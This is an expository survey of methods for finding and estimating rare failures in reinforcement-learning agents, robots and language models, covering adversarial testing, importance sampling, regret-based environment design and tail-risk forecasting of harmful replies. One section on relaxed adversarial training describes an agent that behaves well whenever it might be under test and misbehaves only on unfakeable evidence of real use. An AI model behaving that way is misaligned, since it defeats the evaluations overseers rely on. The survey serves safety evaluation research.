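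Suppose a defence prevents a failure that affects one input in a million, but causes one extra error in every 100 ordinary inputs. For each million inputs, it removes one failure and adds about 10,000 errors. It is worth using only if the rare failure is more than 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

Kohli observed that automatic transcription is fast and quite accurate, but that nobody would rely on it at the United Nations if a mistake could lead to war. The system would make errors at the same rate there as in everyday use, but the consequences would be more serious.

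The number of failures also depends on how much people use the system. If an agent fails once in 10 million episodes, someone who runs it 1,000 times a year would see a failure once every 10,000 years on average, but a million such users would together see about 100 a year. Kohli therefore told Wiblin and Harris that developers should never count on a known defect going unnoticed, because either "nature" or an adversary will find it. An adversary who finds it can trigger it repeatedly, so its natural frequency no longer limits the damage.

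Whether a rare failure matters thus depends on how often it happens, how much harm it does and how widely the agent is used. A search for failures measures none of these, though an engineer who sees the failure may be able to judge the harm. The critics' objection therefore applies more to the mazes that Ruderman and colleagues found, whose frequency is unknown, than to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which also estimated the probability of failure. Its estimate could still mislead a developer if dangerous situations were rarer in the simulator than in the real world.

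Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that developers need to understand a system's behaviour before using it where safety is critical, but can reasonably experiment more freely with a proof of concept.

### Recognizing a failure and building the situation that causes it

Both DeepMind studies relied on a simulator that could score each episode automatically, but for many tasks no program can do this. Kohli illustrated the difficulty by describing a car as something with four wheels that drives, which also fits a child's four-wheeled scooter. One person can correct another's misunderstanding by explaining that people sit inside a car, because the two share most of the concepts involved, but a tester can't assume that a machine shares them.

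AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) describes an experiment with a less mechanical failure test. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The researchers counted the new sentence as a failure if it introduced a new injury, as a stand-in for catastrophic behaviour. Deciding whether a sentence implies a new injury requires understanding the story.

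When failures are rare, even a small error rate in the failure test can ruin an estimate. Suppose a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, but the test wrongly reports a fall in one out of 10,000 harmless episodes. Random testing would produce about 11 false reports for every real fall, and the estimated failure probability would be about 12 times the true value. False reports affect a guided search less. If the humanoid falls once in 33 selected episodes, there would be about 300 real falls for every false report, assuming the selection does not favour harmless episodes that look like falls.

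That assumption is hard to guarantee when the failure test is itself a learned model. A comment on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* favours testing systems against learned models of safety properties, which it treats as good but imperfect specifications. This would extend failure search to behaviour that nobody can define exactly. But a search for episodes that the learned model classifies as unsafe will find the model's mistakes as well as the agent's failures. People can check a few dozen reported cases by hand, but that won't reveal the failures the model missed.

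The tester must also be able to create the situation in which the agent fails. A search in the racing simulator can vary the shape of the track, but it can't reveal that the car skids on wet leaves if the simulator has no leaves. On a real road, testers can't produce every kind of weather on demand or have a drunk driver cross in front of the car.

Kohli compared testing to an exam that adapts to a student's answers, with the tester using each result to choose the next question. The way a car drives a route can reveal something about its policy even if it makes no mistake, which can help the tester choose the next route. This uses more information than a record of crashes alone, but the tester must still be able to set up the next test.

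### Triggers that nobody can construct

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed training an adversary to look for inputs that would make a model behave unacceptably, and penalizing the model for that behaviour. This works only if the adversary can find such inputs, and for very capable systems, some of the situations that matter most may be impossible to construct.

An agent could behave well unless it sees the two prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. A computer could quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could supply them. A search over actual inputs would therefore never trigger the failure. DeepMind's continuation approach would not help either, because weaker versions of the agent would never have encountered the trigger, so the training log would contain no examples of the failure. If someone later factored the number, the agent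 could fail every time it saw the factors.

Such a trigger could arise without anyone planting it. An agent with harmful goals might behave well as long as it could be in a test, and misbehave only when it had evidence of real use that testers could not fake.

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input instead of constructing it. He called such a description a pseudo-input, a condition that some possible inputs satisfy. For example, anyone can write "The input contains the prime factors of this number" without knowing the factors. An overseer then has to work out how the agent would behave if the condition were true. Researchers call this approach relaxed adversarial training because the adversary's task is easier.

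Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, developed the proposal in 2019 and defined a formal penalty for unacceptable behaviour. The basic idea can be expressed with two probabilities. Let A mean that an input met in use fits the description, and let C mean that the agent behaves unacceptably. The risk associated with the description is

P(A) × P(C | A),

where P(C | A) is the probability of unacceptable behaviour when the description fits. If A has a probability of one in a million and the agent would misbehave in 90% of such cases, the risk is 9 × 10^−7. The adversary looks for the description with the highest risk. This product is the probability that A and C both occur, so it can never exceed the agent's total probability of unacceptable behaviour. Even a perfect search for the worst description would therefore give only a lower limit on the total, because many other descriptions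 might cover further failures.

The hard part is estimating P(C | A) when nobody can run the agent on an example. In Hubinger's version, an amplified model inspects the ordinary model and predicts its behaviour. The amplified model is a more capable overseer built from the ordinary model, for instance by letting many copies work together. This approach is plausible because the amplified model should have all the ordinary model's knowledge.

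However, the overseer also needs to understand how the network makes decisions, and Hubinger concluded that progress depends on better tools for seeing inside models. He hoped to separate a network into parts such as its model of the world, its method of searching for actions and its objective. Capable networks may not divide this way, because there could be many ways to reason without these separate parts.

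DeepMind's failure predictor also estimates the chance of failure without running the agent. But Uesato and colleagues could check a prediction by starting an episode from the chosen pose and seeing whether the humanoid fell. An overseer can't run such a check on an input that nobody can construct, so a mistaken judgement could go unnoticed until the situation arose in use.

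## Later searches and risk estimates in simulators and robots, 2019 to 2026

Both DeepMind studies tested agents after training, in simulators that supplied the test cases and scored each episode. Later researchers dropped one or another of these conditions. Some searched for hard environments to train agents on. Others estimated small failure probabilities by controlling random events throughout an episode instead of only at its start. Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its Brain team, has tried to predict real robots' failures from edited photographs and generated video.

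### Why an adversary that only lowers reward builds impossible mazes

A tester who searches for a fixed agent's worst mazes, as Ruderman and colleagues did, can discard impossible layouts afterwards. These layouts do more harm when the search generates the mazes the agent trains on. If a second network, the adversary, places the walls and earns more reward the less the agent earns, its best strategy is to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does, so no action looks better than any other and it stops learning.

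In other tasks, impossible cases are harder to recognize than a walled-off goal. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let an adversary push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They first limited the pushes to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of the run.

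Their remedy, called PAIRED, trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to improve, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same mazes, and the adversary builds the mazes. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The adversary now gets no reward for walling off the goal, because both agents score zero. It gets a reward only if the antagonist does better in the maze than the protagonist, and the antagonist's success shows that the maze can be solved. To reduce noise, the researchers let both agents try each maze several times and subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best.

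The adversary also earns the most regret from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. An agent that reached the goal after M of the T allowed steps scored 1 − 0.9M/T. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in a tenth of the allowed time and the other in eight tenths. The first maze has a regret of 0.91 and the second 0.28. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the easier maze, the adversary has to build a harder one.

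The choice between reward and regret predates machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging a decision by its worst outcome, and Leonard Savage proposed judging it by its worst regret. Dennis and colleagues show the difference with two agents and two environments, the second of which no agent can solve.

| Agent | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Worst score | Largest regret |
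|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Wald's rule prefers agent A, which never succeeds at anything, because agent B loses one point where success is impossible. Savage's rule prefers B.

Average scores can also mislead. In another of their examples, one agent scores 75 in each of five environments, which counts as success. Five other agents each score 100 in four environments but fail in the fifth with a score of 0. These five have a higher average, 80, but their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the first agent. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret yields an agent that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such an agent exists and that the gap between success and failure scores is wider than the range of scores within either. PAIRED is guaranteed to minimize the largest regret only if its three networks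 reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly do as well as they can, but networks that train against each other may never reach one.

The researchers then tested the agents on mazes designed by a person. For each training method, five agents made ten attempts at each maze. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, agents trained against a reward-minimizing adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random layouts in none. In a second maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in nine of 50 attempts (18%), and the other agents never succeeded. PAIRED had taught the agents something about mazes that random layouts had not, but they were still far from reliable.

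Unlike the 2018 studies, PAIRED does not assume that the agent has finished training or that somebody has already specified the environment distribution. The developer supplies only a list of what can vary. But PAIRED gives no failure probability, because the adversary's mazes follow no fixed distribution. The method resembles the maze study, but Dennis and colleagues cite neither DeepMind paper and build instead on earlier work on training robots against adversaries and generating increasingly difficult terrain.

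### What regret can miss

True regret compares an agent with the best possible agent, but PAIRED compares the protagonist only with the antagonist. If both fail in the same maze, the measured regret is zero, just as it would be for a maze with no solution, and the adversary gets no reward for finding it. Such shared weaknesses are plausible, since Ruderman and colleagues found that failures carried over even to agents with different architectures. The antagonist also trains on the adversary's mazes, so it may eventually learn to solve such a maze and expose the protagonist's weakness.

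PAIRED was also difficult to train well. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tested several changes on simulated car racing, a two-legged walker and mazes with up to 60 blocks. One change rewarded the adversary and both agents for varying their choices. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as the leading rival methods, which store high-regret environments and return to them during training.

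*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis at University College London, extends regret to agents that share an environment with other agents. Its training method, MAESTRO, chooses the environment and the opponent together. Suppose an agent's regret against opponent A is 0.6 on each of two race tracks, while its regret against opponent B is 0 on the first track and 0.9 on the second. Average regret is higher against A, at 0.6 compared with 0.45, but the agent has most to learn from racing B on the second track. MAESTRO therefore keeps a separate store of high-regret environments for each opponent. Samvelyan trained agents this way in laser tag and car racing, and tested the racing agents on copies of Formula 1 tracks.

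The thesis also describes MADRID, a method for testing finished agents, which searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong agent for simulated football. MADRID divided the pitch into 160 cells and grouped starting positions by the cell the ball was in. It altered these positions a little at a time and measured regret, which is how much better a reference agent did than TiZero from the same start. For each cell and reference agent, it kept the situation with the highest regret. The resulting map shows weaknesses across the pitch, including one that involves the offside rule.

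MADRID is the closest of these methods to the 2018 maze search, and it fixes two of that search's problems. It counts a low score against TiZero only if the reference agent does better, which excludes positions that are simply hopeless. It also keeps a separate worst case for each cell, so the search cannot spend all its effort on variations of a single defect. Like the maze search, though, it does not estimate how often such positions arise in a match.

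### Environments built for one agent's weaknesses

In these methods, a tester learns where an agent fails and has to work out why. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, look for the reason first and then build environments around it. Their agents search simulated houses for an object such as a bowl or a laptop. The method, WEDGE, works in five steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of episodes and record which ones fail.
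2. Show a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, described by measurements such as the number of rooms on the route, and ask it to write a small program that computes a possible cause of failure.
3. Check the proposed cause on all the recorded episodes. Among other tests, the agent's success rate must differ enough between the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest.
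4. Build episodes with the same difficulty by moving the object, the starting point or the walls.
5. Run the agent five times in each and keep those where it succeeds two or three times, as training material.

The three agents Zhang and colleagues tested had different weaknesses. The success rate of DD-PPO, an agent trained by reinforcement learning in this simulator, differed by 28.5 percentage points depending on how visible the object was. Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on another set of buildings, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash struggled most when they had to travel a large part of the route before the object came into view, with gaps in success of 37.3 and 37.6 points, respectively.

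The researchers compared WEDGE with the same amount of extra training on random episodes and on episodes chosen only because the agent tended to fail in them. They could not change Gemini's weights, so they gave it one worked example in its instructions instead of training it. The table gives success rates in the simulated houses.

| Agent | Before | Random episodes | Hard episodes | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
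|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |

WEDGE did best for all three agents, but the evidence is stronger for DD-PPO than for Gemini. DD-PPO gained 3.5 points over 1,550 test episodes, where chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.3 points between two independent tests. Gemini gained 3.3 points over 300 episodes, where chance would typically produce a difference of about 4. With WEDGE, Uni-NaVid also improved from 69.2% to 73.4% on scans of real buildings that were not used in the extra training. Training on hard episodes instead left it at 69.0%.

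The last step, which keeps only episodes of middling difficulty, reduced DD-PPO's 4,215 candidate episodes to 668. Training on those gave 85.4%, compared with 84.4% for the full set. But this filter also confines the method to common failures. If the agent succeeds in an episode with probability s, the chance of two or three successes in five runs is 10s²(1 − s)². That is 62.5% when s is one half, and about one in 1,000 when s is 99%. It is also about one in 1,000 when s is 1%, so the filter would discard the mazes of the 2018 study, in which agents failed almost every time. Such mazes are of little use for training, though engineers may still learn a great deal from them.

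Zhang and colleagues cite PAIRED among the methods that adapt environments to the learner, but they cite neither of the DeepMind papers. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they don't need failures from weaker versions of the agent, because their finished agents fail in 18% to 59% of episodes. If an agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, the first step of their method would produce fewer than 15 failures in a million episodes.

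### Controlling chance at every step of an episode

The second line of work aims to measure failures that rare. Uesato and colleagues could choose the humanoid's starting pose but not the random events that followed. For many agents, those later events matter more. A car may handle every road safely until a pedestrian steps out just as a sensor misjudges the distance. Corso and colleagues cite *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* as an example of importance sampling that controls only a few fixed parameters, and they extend the technique to every step of the episode. Their work builds directly on the 2018 method's risk estimation, though it also draws on older work in aviation.

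At each step, chance produces some disturbance a, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. Let π(a|s) be its ordinary probability when the system is in state s, and q(a|s) the probability the tester uses instead. An episode of T steps then has the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₀)/q(a₁|s₀)] × [π(a₂|s₁)/q(a₂|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_{T−1})/q(a_T|s_{T−1})].

Everything else in the episode, including the physics and the agent's responses, has the same probability under both schemes and cancels out. The tester therefore needs only the ordinary probabilities of the disturbances, not a formula for the simulator.

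The best q depends on the state. Let F(s) be the chance of eventual failure from state s, and F(s, a) the chance once disturbance a has occurred. If the disturbances are the only source of chance, the ideal choice is

q(a|s) = π(a|s) × F(s, a)/F(s).

For example, an agent might fail once in 1,000 times from a given state, and a strong push that normally has a probability of 1.6% might raise the chance of failure to 5%. The tester should then apply this push with probability 0.016 × 0.05/0.001, or 80%.

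With this q, the weight of one step is F(s)/F(s, a). Since the disturbance determines the next state, F(s, a) is the value of F at the next step. Multiplying the step weights gives F(s₀)/F(s₁) × F(s₁)/F(s₂) and so on, and everything cancels except F(s₀) and the final F, which is 1 for an episode that fails. Every episode therefore ends in failure, with a weight equal to the failure probability from the starting state. The square root in DeepMind's rule is no longer needed because the tester now controls all the randomness that the square root accounted for.

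Nobody knows F in advance, and errors in q multiply across steps. If the weights at 20 steps are each off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of more than 3,000. Corso and colleagues train a neural network to supply q, using methods from reinforcement learning. They first count the worst few per cent of episodes as failures, then tighten the standard until only real failures qualify. This requires a graded measure of how close an episode came to failure, which Uesato and colleagues did not need.

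They tested the method on a controller that keeps a pendulum upright for 20 steps under random pushes. The pendulum fell about once in 40,000 episodes when the push could take five values, and about once in 51,000 when it could take any value. Each method had 50,000 episodes, in which random testing would find only about one fall on average. The table gives the average error over ten repetitions, as a share of the true failure probability.

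| Method | Five possible pushes | Continuous pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, one distribution | 51% | 52% |
| Learned q, one network | 22% | 51% |
| Learned q, two networks | 18% | 10% |
| Learned q, four networks | 11% | 14% |

The lowest errors, 10% and 11%, are about as small as the experiment could detect, because the "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain by about 9% to 10%. They were estimated from 5 million random episodes, which contain only about 100 to 130 falls.

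A pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and a single network with continuous pushes usually learned to produce only one of the two. Its estimates were too low by 51% on average and varied by only about two points between repetitions, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. When Corso and colleagues used two networks, each specialized in one direction, and the estimate was nearly right. They knew that there were two directions, but a tester of a more complicated agent would not know how many networks to use.

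The method has not been shown to scale. Early trials failed when the disturbance at each step consisted of many numbers, and the pendulum runs for only 20 steps, compared with 1,000 for the humanoid.

### From self-driving cars to a four-legged robot

The need for step-by-step control is most obvious in tests of self-driving cars, because many crashes depend on what other people do. Corso and colleagues describe a 2018 simulation in which the adversary moved a pedestrian and added errors to the car's sensors, earning a reward when the car hit the pedestrian. Experts had supplied the ordinary probabilities of these movements and errors. Any estimate of the crash rate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, and inaccuracies in them multiply. If a crash requires three unusual movements in a row, and the model gives each one half its true probability, the estimated rate of such crashes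 is one-eighth of the true rate.

Shuo Feng, now at Tsinghua University, and colleagues have developed such tests for driving since at least 2021. They call the scarcity of failures in random testing the "curse of rarity". Their latest driving method picks out near misses and avoidable crashes, trains a specialist driver on them, and hands control to the specialist when the predicted risk is high. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), with Feng as last author, applies the same approach to robots.

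The criticality world model predicts only the risk of failure. In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot called Go2 crosses uneven ground. At each step, the model scores 10,000 possible bumps and hollows that differ in position, width and height. The simulator then draws the risky ones more often and records the sampling weights. The model learns from the robot's own runs, using the last four steps before a failure as examples of danger, whereas DeepMind relied on weaker agents. Learning from the robot's own runs is feasible because Go2 initially failed about once in 2,800 runs, about 40 times as often as the typical DeepMind humanoid. "Failure" here also includes hard impacts, getting stuck and running out of time.

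He and colleagues used the risky runs to train a specialist, and kept the original policy for ordinary ground. After six rounds, the combined system failed about once in 4,100 runs. They then lowered the predicted risk at which the specialist takes over, choosing the threshold on separate runs, and the failure rate fell to about once in 6,800. Three rounds of training on randomly collected data brought no clear improvement. In 119,920 matched runs, most of them on deliberately difficult ground, the combined system succeeded in 681 where the original policy had failed, but the specialist also introduced new faults, and the system failed in 335 where the original had succeeded.

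These figures, including the rate of one in 2,800, come entirely from simulation and have not been checked against a real Go2. The estimate could also be wrong for the simulated robot. The sampling rule guarantees each bump only 1% of its ordinary probability, so a single step can give an unexpected failure a weight of 100, and the weights multiply over the run. He and colleagues used about 120,000 weighted runs for each version of the robot. The same number of ordinary random runs would have been a practical and useful comparison, because it would have produced about 43 failures of the original version, enough to measure its failure rate to within about 15%.

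The researchers did run real trials with a different robot, an arm that puts a banana on a plate. They used predicted risk to help choose 50 starting positions, and they weighted the results. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). Because the weights were very uneven, the 50 trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers tested each policy separately and worked out afterwards which one the combined system would have chosen, so the combined system did not run in these trials. The trials also didn't test how well the method handles rare failures, because an 11.2% failure rate is not rare.

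The most convincing result comes from a simulated arm that stacked cubes and inserted pegs while outside forces disturbed it. The specialist acted throughout, and the researchers counted failures directly. After 12 rounds of training, the failure rate had fallen from 5.8% to 2.3% with risk-guided data and to 3.4% with random data. He and colleagues cite neither DeepMind paper, although their risk model serves much the same purpose as the 2018 failure predictor. The two are similar because both derive from importance sampling.

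### Predicting a robot's failures from pictures

All the estimates so far require a simulator in which the agent can fail. Robots that work from camera images are hard to simulate because producing images realistic enough for the network can take engineers months. Google DeepMind's researchers have tried two ways around this. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) take photographs from normal operation, use an image generator to change the lighting or add a person beside the table, and estimate how unfamiliar the altered picture is to the robot's policy. This method doesn't require running the robot in the new conditions.

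The tester measures how unfamiliar a new picture is by the distance between the policy's internal representation of it and those of the most similar normal pictures. The tester then sets a threshold so that the share of normal pictures beyond it equals the robot's normal failure rate. The robots in the study succeeded in about 65% of normal trials, so about 35% of normal pictures lie beyond the threshold. If 80% of the pictures with blue lighting lie beyond it, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

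The idea is similar to that behind DeepMind's humanoid predictor, which also compared each case with stored ones and assigned a high risk to unfamiliar poses. But Majumdar and colleagues cite neither of the 2018 papers, and their policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

Majumdar and colleagues tested their predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, covering two policies and 12 changes of conditions, which is a better check than most of this literature has. The predicted success rates were wrong by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. They consider even the larger error roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition, but that seems generous, since chance would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. The predictions ranked the conditions fairly well, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, and parts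 of the ranking would have been hard to guess. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

To improve the robot, the researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where it was predicted to perform worst. After further training, the robot succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other colours of light and background for which it had received no new data.

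The method cannot detect a change that is not visible in the picture, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It is also unsuited to rare failures. For a robot that fails once in 110,000 episodes, the threshold would have to flag one normal picture in 110,000, and a tester would need more than 110,000 pictures to set it.

The other approach lets the policy act in generated video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted the Veo 2 video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The policy sees the predicted images and chooses its next movement, which the generator uses to continue the video. Unlike the 2018 work, this approach doesn't assume that engineers have already built a simulator of the task.

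The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The video simulator ranked the versions accurately, and for the best version it also accurately ranked the effects of a new background, new clutter and new objects. The videos showed some of the reasons for failure. For example, when the robot was told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. Following Majumdar and colleagues, the team then added hazards to the scenes, such as an ambiguous request for "the bottle" when one of the bottles was unsafe to handle. The team reproduced some of the resulting unsafe behaviour on a real robot, so at least those failures were not artefacts of the video generator.

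However, the predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones. This does little harm to a ranking, but it makes it impossible to estimate a small failure probability, because the simulator's false failures would far outnumber the real ones. People also had to watch and judge each eight-second video. If a robot failed once in 100,000 episodes, they would have to watch about 220 hours of video, on average, to see one failure.

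## Rare failures of language models and the agents built on them

A company that puts a language model online gives every customer the same trained network, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen many times a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people already send language models billions of requests a day. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million. It would fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests, but a test of 10,000 requests would have a 99% chance of showing no failures. By the no-failure formula, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion requests.

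Safety training is one reason the failures are rare. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues explain in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that a freshly trained model often produces undesirable text, and that later training makes such text improbable but does not eliminate it.

### One request, ten thousand replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking it at random according to probabilities the network computes. The same request can therefore get thousands of harmless replies and then a harmful one. The request is the initial condition, like the starting pose of DeepMind's humanoid, and the random choice of tokens determines whether the reply is harmful.

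Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small, freely available models with safety training. For each request, they first generated a reply by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. A separate model judged which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
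| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful reply to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave one. The figure for Olmo suggests a lower error rate. If the judge wrongly flagged harmless replies equally often for every model, these errors could account for at most 17.9% of requests, so most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B would still reflect harmful replies.

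Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, they could estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. The method requires access to the model's internal settings, and the altered version has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. The comparison with ordinary sampling excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so the smallest estimates remain largely unchecked.

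Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test, and the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.0015. A developer who measures the risk of one wording precisely may therefore still know little about the risk when another user words the same request differently.

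### Estimating how often random inputs produce a given word

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which only the input is random. Their models always chose the most likely next token, and they tried to estimate how often a random input would lead the model to choose a particular target token. No judge was needed, because the output could be compared directly with the target. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, in which each token was independent of the others.

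Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities for each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each estimation method 2^16 runs of the model, or 65,536. A target with a probability of 10^−7 would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in that many random runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One treated each position in the input separately and sampled tokens more often if they tended to favour the target. The other changed the input one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find tokens that matter in combination. The importance weights were easy to calculate because the original probability of an input was the product of its tokens' probabilities.

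Importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which does not. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally on the way to its output. The main version, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the output stage, a list of 512 numbers for each input.
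2. Split each list into two components, A and B, that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Combine every A with every B, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. Calculate the share of these for which the output stage would choose the target.

Suppose, to simplify, that the model outputs the target only when A and B both take unusual values, each with a probability of one in 10,000. If A and B are independent, the target has a probability of 10^−8. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 6.6 unusual values of each and almost certainly no input with both. Pairing every sampled value of A with every sampled value of B gives about 43 hits among 4.3 billion artificial cases, which matches the true probability. However, uncorrelated components may still depend on each other. If the two unusual values never occur together in real inputs, the true probability is zero, but QLD still returns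 10^−8.

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to how far the target was from being chosen, was barely better than guessing the same constant every time.

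Wu and Hilton nevertheless wanted more work on extrapolation, because searching for an example can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. They imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256-bit outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random puts the probability of that output at about one in 2^256. Extrapolation might also improve training, because an extrapolated estimate could guide it even when nobody has found a failing input. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate, by contrast, in effect trains it on the failures the search found, as with the failing mazes.

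### Newer estimates and their errors

The good results for importance sampling relied on a correction that a tester could not make in practice. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and input distributions with a score that stays finite at zero, so they needed no adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets because it had found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets.

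Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a tiny probability into a series of larger ones. For example, a chance of 10^−8 equals eight successive chances of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies these, varies the copies and repeats the selection until some produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

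When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. The choice of method therefore depends on which mistake is worse. All the errors were large, and their spread across targets was between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. The new method can also generate activations that no real text would produce, and Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a guarantee of safety.

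Another approach, from the Alignment Research Center like Wu and Hilton's, uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes the distribution's averages, correlations and some finer features of its shape. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, they estimated probabilities near 2 in a million to within 30%, although the same amount of random testing would usually find nothing. The method worked on simple networks with random settings, but it does not yet account for the structure that training gives a network, and the researchers name trained networks as a key challenge.

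Real failures also rarely consist of a single token, which a developer could filter out. Dorman and colleagues therefore study whole texts, using a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They estimate, for example, how often it writes a story that is very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual stories. They then reweight the results to recover the original probabilities. They chose such a small model because the method needs many complete texts.

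### Forecasting the worst request from a small test

A developer may have only a thousand test requests, none of which caused a failure, and still need to know whether a hundred thousand would cause one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict floods higher than any on record. They name DeepMind's work on rare driving failures among the research they build on.

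They measure each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the ideal failure predictor f*(x) under another name, and it can be informative even when no reply in the test was harmful. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, the theory suggests that for high scores

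ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

a straight line with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one request in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, the factor is two thirds and the forecast continues as follows.

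| Number of requests | Forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

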